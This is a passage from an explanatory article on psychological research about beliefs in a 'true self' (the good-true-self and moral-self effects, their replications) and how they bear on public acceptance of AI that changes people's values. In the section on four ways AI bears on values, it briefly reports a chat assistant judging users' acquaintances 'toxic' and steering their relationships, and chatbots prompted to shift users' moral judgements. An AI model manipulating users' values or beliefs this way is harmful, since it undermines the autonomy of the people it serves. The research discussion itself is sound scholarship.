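# Beliefs about the true self and public acceptance of AI that changes people's values

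## What do "true self" and "value-changing AI" mean?

The true self is the part of a person that people take to be deepest and most authentic, whether or not such a thing exists. Psychologists and experimental philosophers (philosophers who test ideas by putting questions to ordinary people) study what people count as part of it. Their work is now relevant to artificial intelligence because people ask AI systems how to treat colleagues, partners and children, and some of these exchanges change what the person cares about. Public acceptance of such systems may depend on whether people see a change in someone's values as interference or as that person becoming who they really are.

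Suppose a manager who is harsh with his staff starts using an AI adviser to prepare for difficult conversations. It regularly suggests that he ask a question before criticising, or wait until morning before sending an angry message. After six months he is patient, even on days when he doesn't use the adviser. One colleague thinks the AI has changed him. Another thinks he was always like this underneath and the AI brought it out. They agree about how he behaves, but disagree about whether the patience belongs to his true self.

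### The true self, the surface self and authenticity

Both colleagues would agree that the harshness was his own. In the broad sense, the self includes everything inside a person, such as moods, habits, memories, and both good and bad impulses. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, in *The True Self*, argue that people also pick out a narrower set of features that make someone who they really are. Their examples come from popular fiction. In the musical *Grease*, well-behaved Sandy turns up in leather to win over her classmates, and the audience sees it as a performance. When Scrooge becomes generous in *A Christmas Carol*, readers feel that he has found his real nature. Both characters remain themselves in the broad sense throughout, so the word "self" alone cannot express the difference.

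The surface self lies outside the inner line and consists of the parts of a person that people see as picked up from society or circumstance. Strohminger and colleagues describe the opposite of the true self as superficial or peripheral rather than false, so the manager's temper could be real and still not essential to him.

Experiments have used narrower wording. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, asked participants whether a change in someone came from the true self, "the deepest, most essential aspect of this person's being", or from the surface self, "the things that this person learned from society or others". The first definition is about how central a trait is and the second is about where it came from, so a trait can fit both, as a religion or a mother tongue often does. This makes the wording awkward for AI. If the manager learned patience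 from an AI, and a respondent counts the AI among the "others", the definition comes close to assigning his patience to the surface self before the respondent has thought about him. The respondent can avoid this only by deciding that the AI taught the manager nothing and just removed an obstacle.

Authenticity is an ideal for living, whereas the true self is a supposed part of the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, authenticity means being true to oneself, and in contemporary thought it refers to a way of acting that is worth choosing for its own sake. People usually call conduct authentic when it matches what they take the true self to be. A manager whose true self was patient but who shouted anyway would be living inauthentically.

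### Is he still the same person?

Friends of the manager might say that he has become a different person, meaning that his traits have changed, not that someone else has replaced him. Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual over time, from qualitative similarity, which is being alike in traits. The introductory chapter *What Makes You You* illustrates the difference with two shirts of the same design and size, which are qualitatively the same but are still two shirts. Muhammad Ali and Cassius Clay are numerically the same, because both names refer to one man.

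The manager is numerically the same person but qualitatively less like his earlier self. He still owes his old debts and an apology to the people he shouted at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes the persistence question (what it takes for someone to go on existing) from the characterization question (which properties define someone as the person they are). Someone who "becomes a different person" in the everyday sense still exists but has changed in a defining property.

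Numerical identity also has no degrees. DRZE's *Numerical identity*, from a German reference centre for bioethics, concludes that any talk of a more or less profound change in someone's identity must concern something else. Psychologists in this field very often ask about degrees, such as how far a person is still the same after some change. The answers therefore concern qualitative similarity, especially in the traits people treat as defining. They give no reason to think that an AI that altered someone's morals would end one individual's existence and start another's.

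### Does a true self exist?

The experiments record what people believe, and a widespread belief in a true self is not evidence that one exists. Some psychologists have thought it does, including the influential therapist Carl Rogers, who held that it lies hidden behind a person's "false front". Strohminger and colleagues reject this view for two reasons. First, what people ascribe to someone's true self depends on their own values, so two observers with opposed morals will see different true selves in the same person. Second, the belief resists evidence, because people will credit someone with hidden goodness even when all of that person's behavior suggests otherwise. They conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one.

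Disagreement among observers is the weaker of the two reasons, because they may simply be poor judges of something that exists. The resistance to evidence is a more serious problem, since no observation could count against a self that may stay hidden indefinitely.

The three authors were also less sure of the verdict than they appear in print. In *Nina Strohminger's response*, a reply to commentators, Strohminger explained that an editor had pressed for the passage and that all three would have preferred to stay agnostic, although she had since become glad it was included. Brent Strickland had challenged the verdict in *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, published by the International Cognition & Culture Institute. Strohminger was open to a limited version of his view, in which a person's sense of their own true self tracks something real and fairly coherent, such as their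 personal values. But she would then want to drop the name "true self", because it implies a deep inner reality that the idea cannot support.

For the manager, this means the colleagues' dispute may have no correct answer. It can still have consequences if people's willingness to let an AI influence their values depends on what they believe about the self.

### Four ways an AI can bear on a person's values

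Value-changing AI is any AI system that shifts what a person values, on purpose or as a side effect. Values here are broader than opinions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating them as goals that hold across situations and that people rank against one another. Persuading the manager to forgive one late report changes a verdict, whereas the adviser has changed a value if he comes to rank patience above getting his way, at work and elsewhere.

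**Advice.** The manager asks the AI what he should do, the AI answers, and he makes the decision. An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that gives people advice on moral questions. General chat assistants already do this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found some in which the assistant judged third parties "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. They were looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. We can infer little from that figure about how common ordinary moral advice is.

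**Persuasion.** Here the system is meant to change people's values in a particular direction. For example, the manager's employer might instruct the adviser to make its managers gentler, whatever they ask about. Systems that can do this also exist. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Teng's group in which five-minute chats with a chatbot prompted to shift moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

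**Side effects of ordinary use.** The manager may have changed without anyone intending it, simply because he read so many calm drafts that calm became his habit. Rahman and colleagues tested for this kind of influence with three commercial models. Their prompt named no values and told the models to help people think through a dilemma without advocating any value or recommending an action. They still found a brief shift towards self-regarding values, which had mostly gone by the next task. Social media feeds and recommender systems may do something similar on a larger scale. *Constructive Alignment* makes that case, though the largest experiment it cites, on 689,003 Facebook users, measured the emotions people expressed, not their values.

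**Acting on extrapolated values.** Extrapolated values are the values a person would hold under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. An AI that acts on them would work out that the manager would want to be patient if he understood what his temper does to his staff, and would then act for him accordingly. AI agents that act on a guess about what their user wants now are in everyday use, but systems that reliably work out what the user would want after years of reflection are still proposals. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, under which a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. A more modest proposal is an adviser that reports the judgement of an ideally informed and impartial observer.

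An AI can act on a person's extrapolated values without changing the person. For example, it might answer leave requests and draw up the rota as a more patient version of a manager would. His staff would get a gentler workplace, but he would stay as short-tempered as before, so there would be no question of whether the AI had changed him or brought out his true self. People could still ask whether those values are his, and whether the AI was entitled to act on them before he held them. These questions about ownership and permission are closer to those that arise when a relative makes medical decisions for someone who cannot speak. A person might refuse any device that altered their character but let an AI act on their better judgement, or might welcome help in becoming patient but resent an AI that acted as though they already were. We therefore can't assume that findings about how people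 react to changes in character apply here.

In practice the separation may not hold for long. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) contains a simulation in which each user has a personal assistant that acts on an inferred picture of the user's values. In simplified notation, its rule for the assistant's influence is

$$\Delta V = \Phi \cdot (M - V)$$

where $V$ is what the user values now, $M$ is the assistant's picture of those values, and $\Phi$ is the strength of the influence, which depends among other things on how likely the person is to use the assistant and how susceptible they are. The user drifts towards the picture. Suppose the manager now scores 6 out of 10 on patience, the assistant's picture of him dates from his harsh days and stands at 3, and $\Phi$ is 0.1. One step then takes him down by 0.3, back towards the man he used to be. An extrapolated picture would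 stand above his present score and draw him upwards. The equation is an assumption built into a simulation, and nobody has measured $\Phi$ in real users by this route. It does make a plausible point, which is that an assistant can change a person merely by treating them, day after day, as someone slightly different from who they are.

### How researchers study these beliefs

Most of the evidence on the true self comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before they answer questions. Each of Lee and Feldman's vignettes asked participants to imagine someone different from them in almost every way, then said that this person used to behave in one way and now behaves in another. For each moral topic, about half of the participants read about a change for the better and the rest read about the reverse. Because the two versions differ only in the direction of change, a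 difference in the answers suggests that the direction caused it. A limitation is that participants read only a sentence or two about the stranger, whereas the manager's colleagues have known him for years.

Vignettes of this kind also measure only what people believe about selves. Asking people in a survey whether they would use an AI adviser measures what they say they accept, and giving them one in an experiment measures what they do. People may say they would never take moral guidance from a machine and then take it.

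Participants usually answer on a numbered scale, and researchers compare the averages, or means. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how far a change reflected the true self, Lee and Feldman report a mean of 68.4 for improvements and 54.9 for deteriorations. Whether a gap of 13.5 points is large depends on how widely the answers scatter. Cohen's *d* expresses this by dividing the gap between two means by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance of answers from their mean:

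$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

The standard deviations here were 20.3 and 24.8, which combine to about 22.7, so *d* is about 0.6. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.6 would mean that roughly 73 per cent of the ratings for improvements were above the average rating for deteriorations, though the two sets of ratings would still overlap considerably.

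Lee and Feldman themselves report a *d* of 0.87 for this comparison. Their figure matches the result of converting the test statistic with a formula meant for two separate groups of people, although every participant in their study rated both kinds of change. Small differences in *d* between studies can therefore come solely from how it was calculated.

Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, which makes it harder to look for a result they like afterwards and present it as the one they expected. In a Registered Report, reviewers also assess the plan and accept the study in principle before the results are known. Lee and Feldman's study was a Registered Report, and Peer Community in Registered Reports, the platform that reviewed it, certified that none of the data existed before that acceptance. The procedure guards against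 selective reporting but cannot correct a badly worded question, so the doubt about defining the surface self by what a person learned from others remains.

None of the stories in that study involved an AI, but one was about a boss who changed for the better or for the worse. Participants attributed most of the improvements in the other stories to the true self. When the boss improved, however, 224 participants credited the surface self and 180 the true self.

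## Do people think moral improvement reveals who someone really is?

In most of the stories researchers have tested, people attribute a change to a person's true self more readily when they judge it morally good than when they judge it morally bad. The story about a boss is an exception. This pattern is called the good-true-self effect, and the standard demonstration is a set of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014). Other researchers have since repeated the first two studies on a larger scale, used the design in other countries and disputed what the effect means.

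### The first study and its questions

In the first study, 130 people read twelve short stories online. In one story, some participants read that a man named Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, and others read the reverse. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues reused the whole design in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* and printed the two questions that followed each story. The first was "what aspect of Omar's personality caused him to treat ethnic minorities with respect", and participants could choose his true self, his surface self or neither. For the second, they rated how far Omar, behaving as he now does, is being "true to the deepest, most essential aspects of his being", from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very much so).

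The first question is about where the change came from, and the second is about whether Omar's present conduct fits him. Someone might answer them differently, thinking that Omar learned respect from his wife and also that he is truest to himself when he shows it.

Every participant read about four moral improvements, four moral deteriorations and four changes without moral content, such as a switch from PCs to Macs. On both questions, people connected improvements with the true self more than they did deteriorations. After setting aside stable differences between participants, the analysis found that the type of change accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in answers to the first question and 33 per cent for the second. Lee and Feldman thought these figures were probably too high, as first estimates from small samples often are.

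### What 803 people answered

Their own study repeated the design with 803 Americans in 2022. They removed names and genders from the stories and added separate 0–100 scales for the true self and the surface self. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Improvements | Deteriorations | Neutral changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes credited to the true self, out of four | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Person is now being true to their deepest self (9-point scale) | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
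| Change reflects the true self (0–100) | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Change reflects the surface self (0–100) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

In the first row, participants credited 68 per cent of the improvements to the true self, but also 54 per cent of the deteriorations. They were less likely to see a change for the worse as an expression of the true self, but they still did so more often than not. Short summaries of this research tend to miss this, saying that people attribute good changes to the true self and bad ones to something else. Both kinds of moral change also scored well above the neutral ones, which fits the separate finding that people treat moral traits as especially central to identity.

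On the 9-point scale, deteriorations instead rank below neutral changes, probably because this is the question about fit. A participant could think that a man's new cruelty came from deep within him and still feel that he is less true to himself than a man who has only switched from preferring dogs to preferring cats. Lee and Feldman did not test this explanation.

The last row shows that when participants could rate the surface self separately, they gave it the same score for improvements and deteriorations. They attributed bad changes less to the true self than good ones, but no more to society or other people. These averages therefore don't support the idea that observers blame bad behaviour on outside influences. The forced choice can make it look as if they do, because giving more credit to one self usually means giving less to the other.

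The results varied a great deal between stories. The difference was largest for the terrorism story, in which 77 per cent of participants attributed the improvement to the true self and 46 per cent the deterioration. The figures were 65 and 35 per cent for the alcoholism story, and 79 and 50 per cent for the police officer. For the romantic partner they were 63 and 68 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance, and the original study had also found no effect for that story. The pattern reversed for the boss, at 44 per cent for the improvement and 59 per cent for the deterioration. Lee and Feldman's text mentions only the romantic partner as an exception, but their item-by-item results show the reversal for the boss, which is far too large to put down to chance.

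Nobody has tested why the story about the boss gave a different result. People may expect a boss to learn good management on the job, from training or from superiors. But that would not by itself explain the difference, because the stories about policing and business also involve jobs, and they produced some of the largest effects in the expected direction.

The reversal also disappears on the question about fit, where participants rated the improved boss as truer to himself than the worsened one. The same pattern held in all eight moral stories, though the difference was smallest for the boss (*d* = 0.20, against 1.15 for alcoholism). So on average, participants tended to attribute his improvement to things he had learned and still thought it suited him. Colleagues of the manager with the AI adviser might likewise agree that his patience came from outside and also feel that he is more himself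 now.

The size of the effect depended on which stories participants read. Lee and Feldman kept the original design of two fixed sets, so everyone who read about an improved boss also read about an improved parent and a worsened police officer. Participants given that set credited 2.47 improvements and 2.16 deteriorations to the true self. Those given the other set credited 2.97 and 2.13, a gap more than twice as wide. In a review published with the recommendation that accepted the study, *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* (Chambers, 2025), Sergio Barbosa raised this and suggested that full randomisation would have been better. The direction of the effect is secure, but its average size partly reflects the choice of these eight stories.

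### Whose idea of "good" counts?

In the first study, the researchers had decided which changes were good. Lee and Feldman checked, and participants agreed with the researchers on every story, usually by a wide margin. But if nearly everyone thinks that respecting minorities is good, it is hard to tell whether an observer who credits Omar's respect to his true self is applying personal values or a standard that the whole society shares.

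The second study by Newman and colleagues separated these possibilities by using changes that Americans disagree about. Four went in a conservative direction: from homosexual to heterosexual, from unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheist to religious and from promiscuous to monogamous. Four went in a liberal direction, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment and from sexist to egalitarian. For each person who changed, participants rated how much they agreed that "there was always something deep within them calling them to" behave in the new way, and that this true self had then emerged.

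In the replication, liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 on the 9-point scale and the conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63. (Lee and Feldman's running text swaps the two conservative figures, but their table has them the right way round.)

Liberals and conservatives read the same stories about strangers and answered the same question, but they ranked the strangers' changes in opposite orders. The difference must therefore come from the observers, not from something in the stories, such as whether the person had become more restrained or more conventional. Each group saw the true self emerging when a stranger moved towards that group's own values.

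Comparing liberals with conservatives doesn't isolate the effect of moral views, because researchers can't randomly assign people's politics and the two groups also differ in factual beliefs. For example, a liberal who thinks that sexual orientation is fixed from birth has a reason to doubt that a gay man's "true" heterosexuality emerged, whatever their moral views. Some of the liberal changes, such as becoming generous after being greedy or ceasing to vandalise abortion clinics, also have broad appeal. This may be why ratings of the liberal changes varied so little with politics, from 5.54 among the most conservative participants to 6.22 among the most liberal. Ratings of the conservative changes fell from 7.03 to 4.34 across the same range.

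The crossover was also much stronger in the replication, where it accounted for 35 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with about 4 per cent in the original study of 201 people. This is probably partly because the original made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", whereas Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other", which took 171 people with less settled loyalties out of the comparison. Changes in American politics between 2014 and 2022 and a different rating scale could also have contributed.

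In their third study, Newman and colleagues described to participants a man named Mark, whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and coaches people to resist it, but is himself attracted to men. In the other, he is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and coaches people to overcome their negative feelings about it, but has such feelings himself. Participants said whether Mark's feelings, his beliefs or both belonged to his true self. *Good Selves, True Selves*, by Faraci and Shoemaker, two philosophers who are sceptical of the standard interpretation, reproduces the stories and the main percentages.

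| What belongs to Mark's true self | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Mark: only his attraction to men | 57% | 26% |
| Religious Mark: both attraction and belief | 30% | 42% |
| Secular Mark: only his negative feelings | 38% | 68% |
| Secular Mark: both feelings and belief | 43% | 20% |

Liberals more often left Mark's belief out of his true self when he condemned homosexuality, and conservatives more often did so when he accepted it. Neither a theory that equates the true self with considered belief nor one that equates it with raw feeling can explain this. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes the result too simply, as though each side included the belief it shared and excluded the one it rejected. About four in five liberals counted the secular Mark's distaste as part of his true self,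 alone or together with his belief. Observers' values clearly affect their answers, but people also seem somewhat inclined to count feelings as part of the true self regardless of those values.

### Does the effect appear when nobody mentions a true self?

"True self" is an odd phrase to find in a questionnaire, and participants may have been guessing at its meaning. The evidence would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared in judgements people make every day.

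Newman, De Freitas and Knobe looked for this belief in four kinds of judgment where earlier researchers had found puzzling differences in how people treat good and bad behaviour. One is the judgment of what a person values. In one of the original stories, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and gives in to it. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and gives in to it. In both, he wishes the pull would go away. People tend to say that the first Jim does not value discrimination but the second Jim values equality. If valuing something just meant approving of it on reflection, neither Jim would value the thing that tempts him.

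The second difference is that people are more willing to call a contented person happy if they approve of how that person lives. The third is that people attribute weakness of will less often to someone who gives in to a good impulse than to someone who gives in to a bad one. The fourth concerns praise and blame. People blame a man less for smashing a car window in a blind rage than for doing it calmly, but they praise a man as much for giving away his coat in a rush of sympathy as for doing so after deliberation.

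Newman and colleagues proposed a single explanation, that people first judge whether the impulse is good and, if it is, place it inside the true self. This then affects what they say about the person's values, happiness, will or responsibility. In the first four experiments, the researchers reused earlier researchers' stories, added a question about the true self, and tested statistically whether the moral difference affected people's judgements through their true-self answers (mediation). They report that it did in all four. Mediation alone can't establish causes, because people might base their true-self answers on their verdicts about praise or happiness. So in a fifth experiment, the researchers changed participants' beliefs about the person's true self and measured the effect on all four judgements. Faraci and Shoemaker mention that some participants in this research learned that a character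 was "fundamentally evil" deep down, and those participants did attribute bad actions to his true self.

That last detail means that people assume a stranger's true self is good when they have no other information, but may give up that assumption depending on what they learn.

### Misanthropes, other cultures and oneself

Perhaps the effect just reflects a cheerful view of people, or an American one. De Freitas and colleagues tested both possibilities.

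For the first, they recruited 280 Americans and measured misanthropy with five statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". Each participant read six improvements or six deteriorations, including the story about Omar. Some then predicted whether the person would go back to the old behaviour, and the rest answered the question about being true to one's deepest self. Misanthropes were more likely to predict a return to bad behaviour, but their view of the true self was no different from other people's. Even the most misanthropic rated improvements as truer to the deepest self than deteriorations, with averages of 5.92 and 4.10 out of 9.

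The most misanthropic group had only about 39 members, so the study could have missed a modest difference. A second experiment strengthens the case because it avoided the phrase "true self". Participants considered an assassin who wavers between his trade and a peaceful job, or a robber in a similar position, and judged whether he showed weakness of will when he abandoned his decision. The misanthropes again showed the usual pattern, with their ratings for giving in to a good impulse and giving in to a bad one almost four points apart on a 7-point scale.

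De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect across cultures by giving the original twelve stories to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Psychologists often describe Americans as having an independent view of the self, centred on private inner qualities, and people in the other three countries as having an interdependent view, centred on relationships. Consistent with this, when participants completed twenty sentences beginning "I am", Americans mentioned relationships and groups least and Russians most. But the gap between improvements and deteriorations did not differ detectably among the four countries on either question.

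The number of improvements people attributed to the true self differed by country. Of four improvements, Americans attributed an average of 2.51 to the true self and Russians 2.15, but Singaporeans attributed only 1.77 and Colombians 1.68, which is fewer than half. People in all four countries attributed improvements to the true self more often than deteriorations, but the idea that improvement usually comes from within seems more American.

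The three non-American samples were university students, and the attention check removed 40 per cent of the Singaporeans. Radu Umbres, another commentator on the work of Strohminger and her co-authors, objected that rural people without higher education might answer differently. In her reply, *A friendly desultory philippic*, Strohminger accepted the point and said the work did not prove that the belief is universal. She added that students from East and West do differ when researchers ask about the self in general, so a student sample can reveal cultural differences.

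People also think their own true selves are morally good, and better than other people's. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how true the statement "my true-self is morally good" was. The average was 82.8, compared with 71.8 for the average person's true self. For "morally bad", the averages were 15.0 and 27.2. These general opinions only weakly predicted how the same participants judged the stories, with correlations no higher than 0.28.

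A person's own bad behaviour may also have an effect that a stranger's does not. In Christy (2016), participants who thought about immoral things they had done felt afterwards that they knew themselves less well, and this generally held after controlling for self-esteem. People don't seem to simply dismiss their own immoral acts as coming from a surface self.

### Why would people believe this?

In a commentary for the International Cognition & Culture Institute, Brent Strickland asks why, when a violent drunk becomes a model citizen, people assume that something deep inside him caused the change.

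To explain the good-true-self effect, De Freitas and colleagues favour psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are. Children show this tendency early, and it takes similar forms across cultures, which would explain why the effect varies so little between the groups they tested. People also describe the true self in the terms they use for essences, and the more a trait seems to belong to it, the more they regard that trait as inborn and unchangeable. The tendency to see a true nature as good extends beyond people. In an earlier experiment, participants read about a country with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, and they tended to say that the good laws reflected the country's true essence. Researchers have found similar results for scientific papers, bands and universities.

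The results for countries and papers are the best evidence for this view, because no theory about human kindness would predict them. But essentialism explains only why people look for a hidden core, not why they think the core is good. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people think of a thing's essence in terms of its purpose, and believe the purpose of a human being is to be morally good. They present this as a possibility for future work and did not test it directly.

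Another explanation is optimism. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy suggested that belief in a good true self resembles people's inflated opinion of their own abilities, and Gloria Origgi suggested that it protects reputations, since it lets us look mediocre but still be good deep down. Strohminger replied that neither proposal explains why people think the same of strangers, who in the standard stories differ from them in almost every way. The findings on misanthropes also count against optimism. Still, the 11-point gap between people's own true selves and the average person's suggests that some self-flattery adds to a more general belief. Strohminger also described research with George Newman in which participants preferred to attribute good behaviour both to the true self and to the self in the broad sense. Some of the effect could therefore be a general tendency to connect people with their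 good deeds.

Lee and Feldman lean towards the view that believing people are good deep down serves a social function. If people believe that everyone is really decent, they may find it easier to behave decently and to expect it from others. As evidence, they report that participants who saw a change as in line with social norms also tended to credit it to the true self. But the correlations are weak. For improvements, the correlation was 0.15 on the 9-point scale, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation, and there was none on the forced choice. People may also assume that their own values are the norm, in which case perceived norms would add little to the finding about liberals and conservatives.

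Christy gives the functional account firmer support by arguing that people feel they know themselves less well after doing wrong, and that this feeling helps them regulate their conduct. If doing wrong makes people feel estranged from themselves, they have a reason to stop. This would explain how the belief is useful to the person who holds it, and perhaps why it persists. It does not explain how an observer reading two sentences about Omar reaches a judgement, so the account competes with essentialism less than it first appears to.

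### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people generally assume the true self is good. They had 307 people read about Tom, a proud racist who sees a black man fall in the street. In some versions, Tom was brought up to respect everyone and chose racism as an adult. In others, he learned racism as a child on an isolated island. He either spits on the man or, against his own beliefs, helps him up.

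Participants blamed Tom less for spitting if he had grown up with racism than if he had chosen it (5.5 against 6.6 out of 7), and they thought the spitting expressed his true self less. A racist upbringing did not make his helping seem less his own. Both results fit the good-true-self effect. But when Tom had come to racism by himself, participants attributed the spitting to his true self much more than the helping, and they blamed him for spitting more than they praised him for helping (6.6 against 4.3). If people believe everyone is good underneath, they should have attributed the helping to his true self instead.

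A defender of the effect could answer that the two acts are not a fair comparison, because spitting on someone is worse than helping him up is good. Faraci and Shoemaker concede that they cannot rule this out. Another problem is that the stories describe Tom as a proud racist, and the helping versions add that he would usually spit. Participants had nearly been told what he was like, so they may have seen his one kind act as a lapse. Omar, by contrast, has changed his behaviour permanently, as far as anyone knows. The Tom experiment therefore limits the effect more than it refutes it, and the limit resembles the one in the research on "fundamentally evil" characters.

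Their second example doesn't have this problem. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a plan without caring how it will affect the environment. If the plan harms the environment, people say he harmed it intentionally, but if the plan helps, they don't say he helped it intentionally. Here people seem to blame the chairman for the bad outcome but give him no credit for the good one.

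Faraci and Shoemaker propose that observers give people the benefit of the doubt when an outside explanation is readily available. Rage can explain the smashed window, and an isolated childhood can partly explain Tom's behavior. The chairman has no such excuse, so people take his indifference to be his own. This leniency might come from a belief in universal goodness, but it might also come from ordinary politeness towards strangers.

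The replication's item results fit this proposal well. Participants were least willing to attribute a change for the worse to the true self in the alcoholism story, where drinking is an obvious explanation, and next least willing in the terrorism story, which in the original wording was set in a culture that supports terrorism. They were most willing when a romantic partner, a parent or a boss turned bad, and none of these stories offers an obvious excuse. This pattern is only suggestive, because it was noticed after the fact in eight stories. It also leaves half of the boss result unexplained, since the lack of an excuse for turning bad is no reason to deny that a boss's improvement reflects the true self.

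If the proposal is right, people should be less lenient when they have something at stake. Faraci and Shoemaker point out that all the participants were sitting at a computer or in a classroom, judging strangers who had not harmed them, and that people might answer very differently if their own car window had been broken. The standard stories can't show whether this is true. For example, an employee a manager shouted at for three years might be less ready than an outside observer to see the now-patient manager as the real one.

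### Do people think their enemies are good underneath?

Umbres objected that people who hate the Roma or the Jews don't appear to believe that members of these groups are good deep down. Strohminger cited then-unpublished research by De Freitas and Mina Cikara, in which people became less hostile to outgroup members when encouraged to think about those members' true selves. She inferred that even racists might concede under pressure that the people they fear are good deep down. She also allowed that some groups may be too loathed for the effect to extend to them, and that psychopaths may be another exception.

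The experiment only partly answers Umbres. It shows that people can find goodness in an outgroup member when a researcher directs their attention to it, but not that they look for it unprompted, as the standard studies suggest they do with a neutral stranger.

De Freitas and colleagues point out that people often attribute a bad essence to a category, such as Arab immigrants, but a good one to a named member of it. The same observer could therefore believe that Jafri is good at heart and still think badly of the group he belongs to. The researchers suspect that people ascribe purposes to individuals and categories differently, but they leave the question open.

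## Which changes make someone seem like a different person?

The stories about Omar and the boss dealt with where a change came from and whether it suited the person. Other experiments measure how much people think a change alters who someone is. Their main result, called the moral-self effect, is that people judge a change in someone's moral traits to alter that person's identity more than a change in memory, preferences or perception does.

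This goes against a philosophical tradition, usually traced to John Locke, in which memory makes someone the same person over time. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) compared memory with other possible bases of identity in five online studies of Americans.

### Brain transplants and pills

In the first study, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant in 2049 who injures his head in a car crash. Surgeons save him by replacing the damaged parts of his brain with stock tissue. Each participant read one of five endings. In the control ending, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the other four, he has lost one thing and is otherwise unchanged. Participants then rated their agreement that the recipient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), so a higher number means a greater perceived change of identity.

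| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories from before the accident | 3.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral point of 4, and even that average was closer to neutral than to complete disagreement. A man who can't recognize objects such as a cup or a door has a severe disability, yet participants thought him hardly less Jim than the man in the control version, and the small difference could be chance. They were therefore not just rating how badly the injury had damaged his life.

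When participants explained their answers, 61 per cent of the conscience group volunteered that morality gives a person his identity. Only 34 per cent of the amnesia group said the same of memory. One person in the amnesia group who didn't say this thought amnesia mattered because a man who had forgotten everything he ever learned would end up with a different character.

In the second study, 209 people imagined a pill that permanently removes one trait and leaves everything else alone. For each of 62 traits, they rated how much the pill would change someone, from 0 per cent ("They're the same person as before") to 100 per cent ("They're completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 60.7 per cent, personality traits such as shyness 51.8, desires and preferences 40.4, memories 39.2 and perception 37.7.

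Scores for the memory items varied widely around their average. Losing one's traumatic memories scored 65.5, higher than ten of the twelve moral items. Losing memories of time spent commuting scored 21.7, lower than losing one's nearsightedness (32.0). Two further items described almost the same deficit, but losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0 and losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 18.9. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity because of the relationships they sustain. That seems right, but it also means that the ranking of categories depends partly on which items the researchers chose. If most of the memory items had been about weddings, funerals and childhood homes, the category's average might have been much closer to the moral one.

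### Souls, reincarnation and an old friend

Two of the remaining studies used supernatural stories. In one, 318 people imagined that Jim's soul had moved into a new body and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each of his traits would go with it. Moral traits averaged 4.73, memories 4.21, desires 4.14, perceptual traits 2.36 and bodily traits 2.19. The order was the same for people who believe in souls and people who don't.

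In the other study, 118 people imagined a case of reincarnation and chose which trait in each of ten pairs was more likely to have survived it. Participants picked every moral trait more often than any personality trait. They chose "honest" in 89 per cent of its pairings and "wholesome", the least chosen moral trait, in 58.5 per cent, but "smart" in only 38.1 per cent. However, the instructions said that the person's "true self" had survived, and all ten moral traits were virtues. The results may therefore reflect a belief that the true self is good as much as a belief about morality in general.

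The last study is the closest to ordinary life. Seventy-nine people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25, and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his true self. Moral changes averaged 62.3 out of 100, compared with 45.3 for personality, 38.1 for basic cognition such as attention span, 36.1 for memory, 31.1 for preferences and 29.7 for perception. In this study, every moral item scored higher than every item of any other kind. Some of the changes were improvements similar to the one in the manager with the AI adviser, such as becoming forgiving (61.9) and becoming tenderhearted (58.0).

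Participants also estimated how common each change is. The rarer changes scored lower, so rarity alone does not explain why moral change stood out.

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report successfully replicating the 2014 paper and adding comparisons of morality with ideology and religion. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists theirs as the only replication attempt in its replication atlas. The original studies had left it unclear how much religion matters, because losing religious piety scored lowest of the twelve moral items in the pill study, but becoming spiritual came fourth out of fourteen in the study of the old friend.

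### Families who have watched it happen

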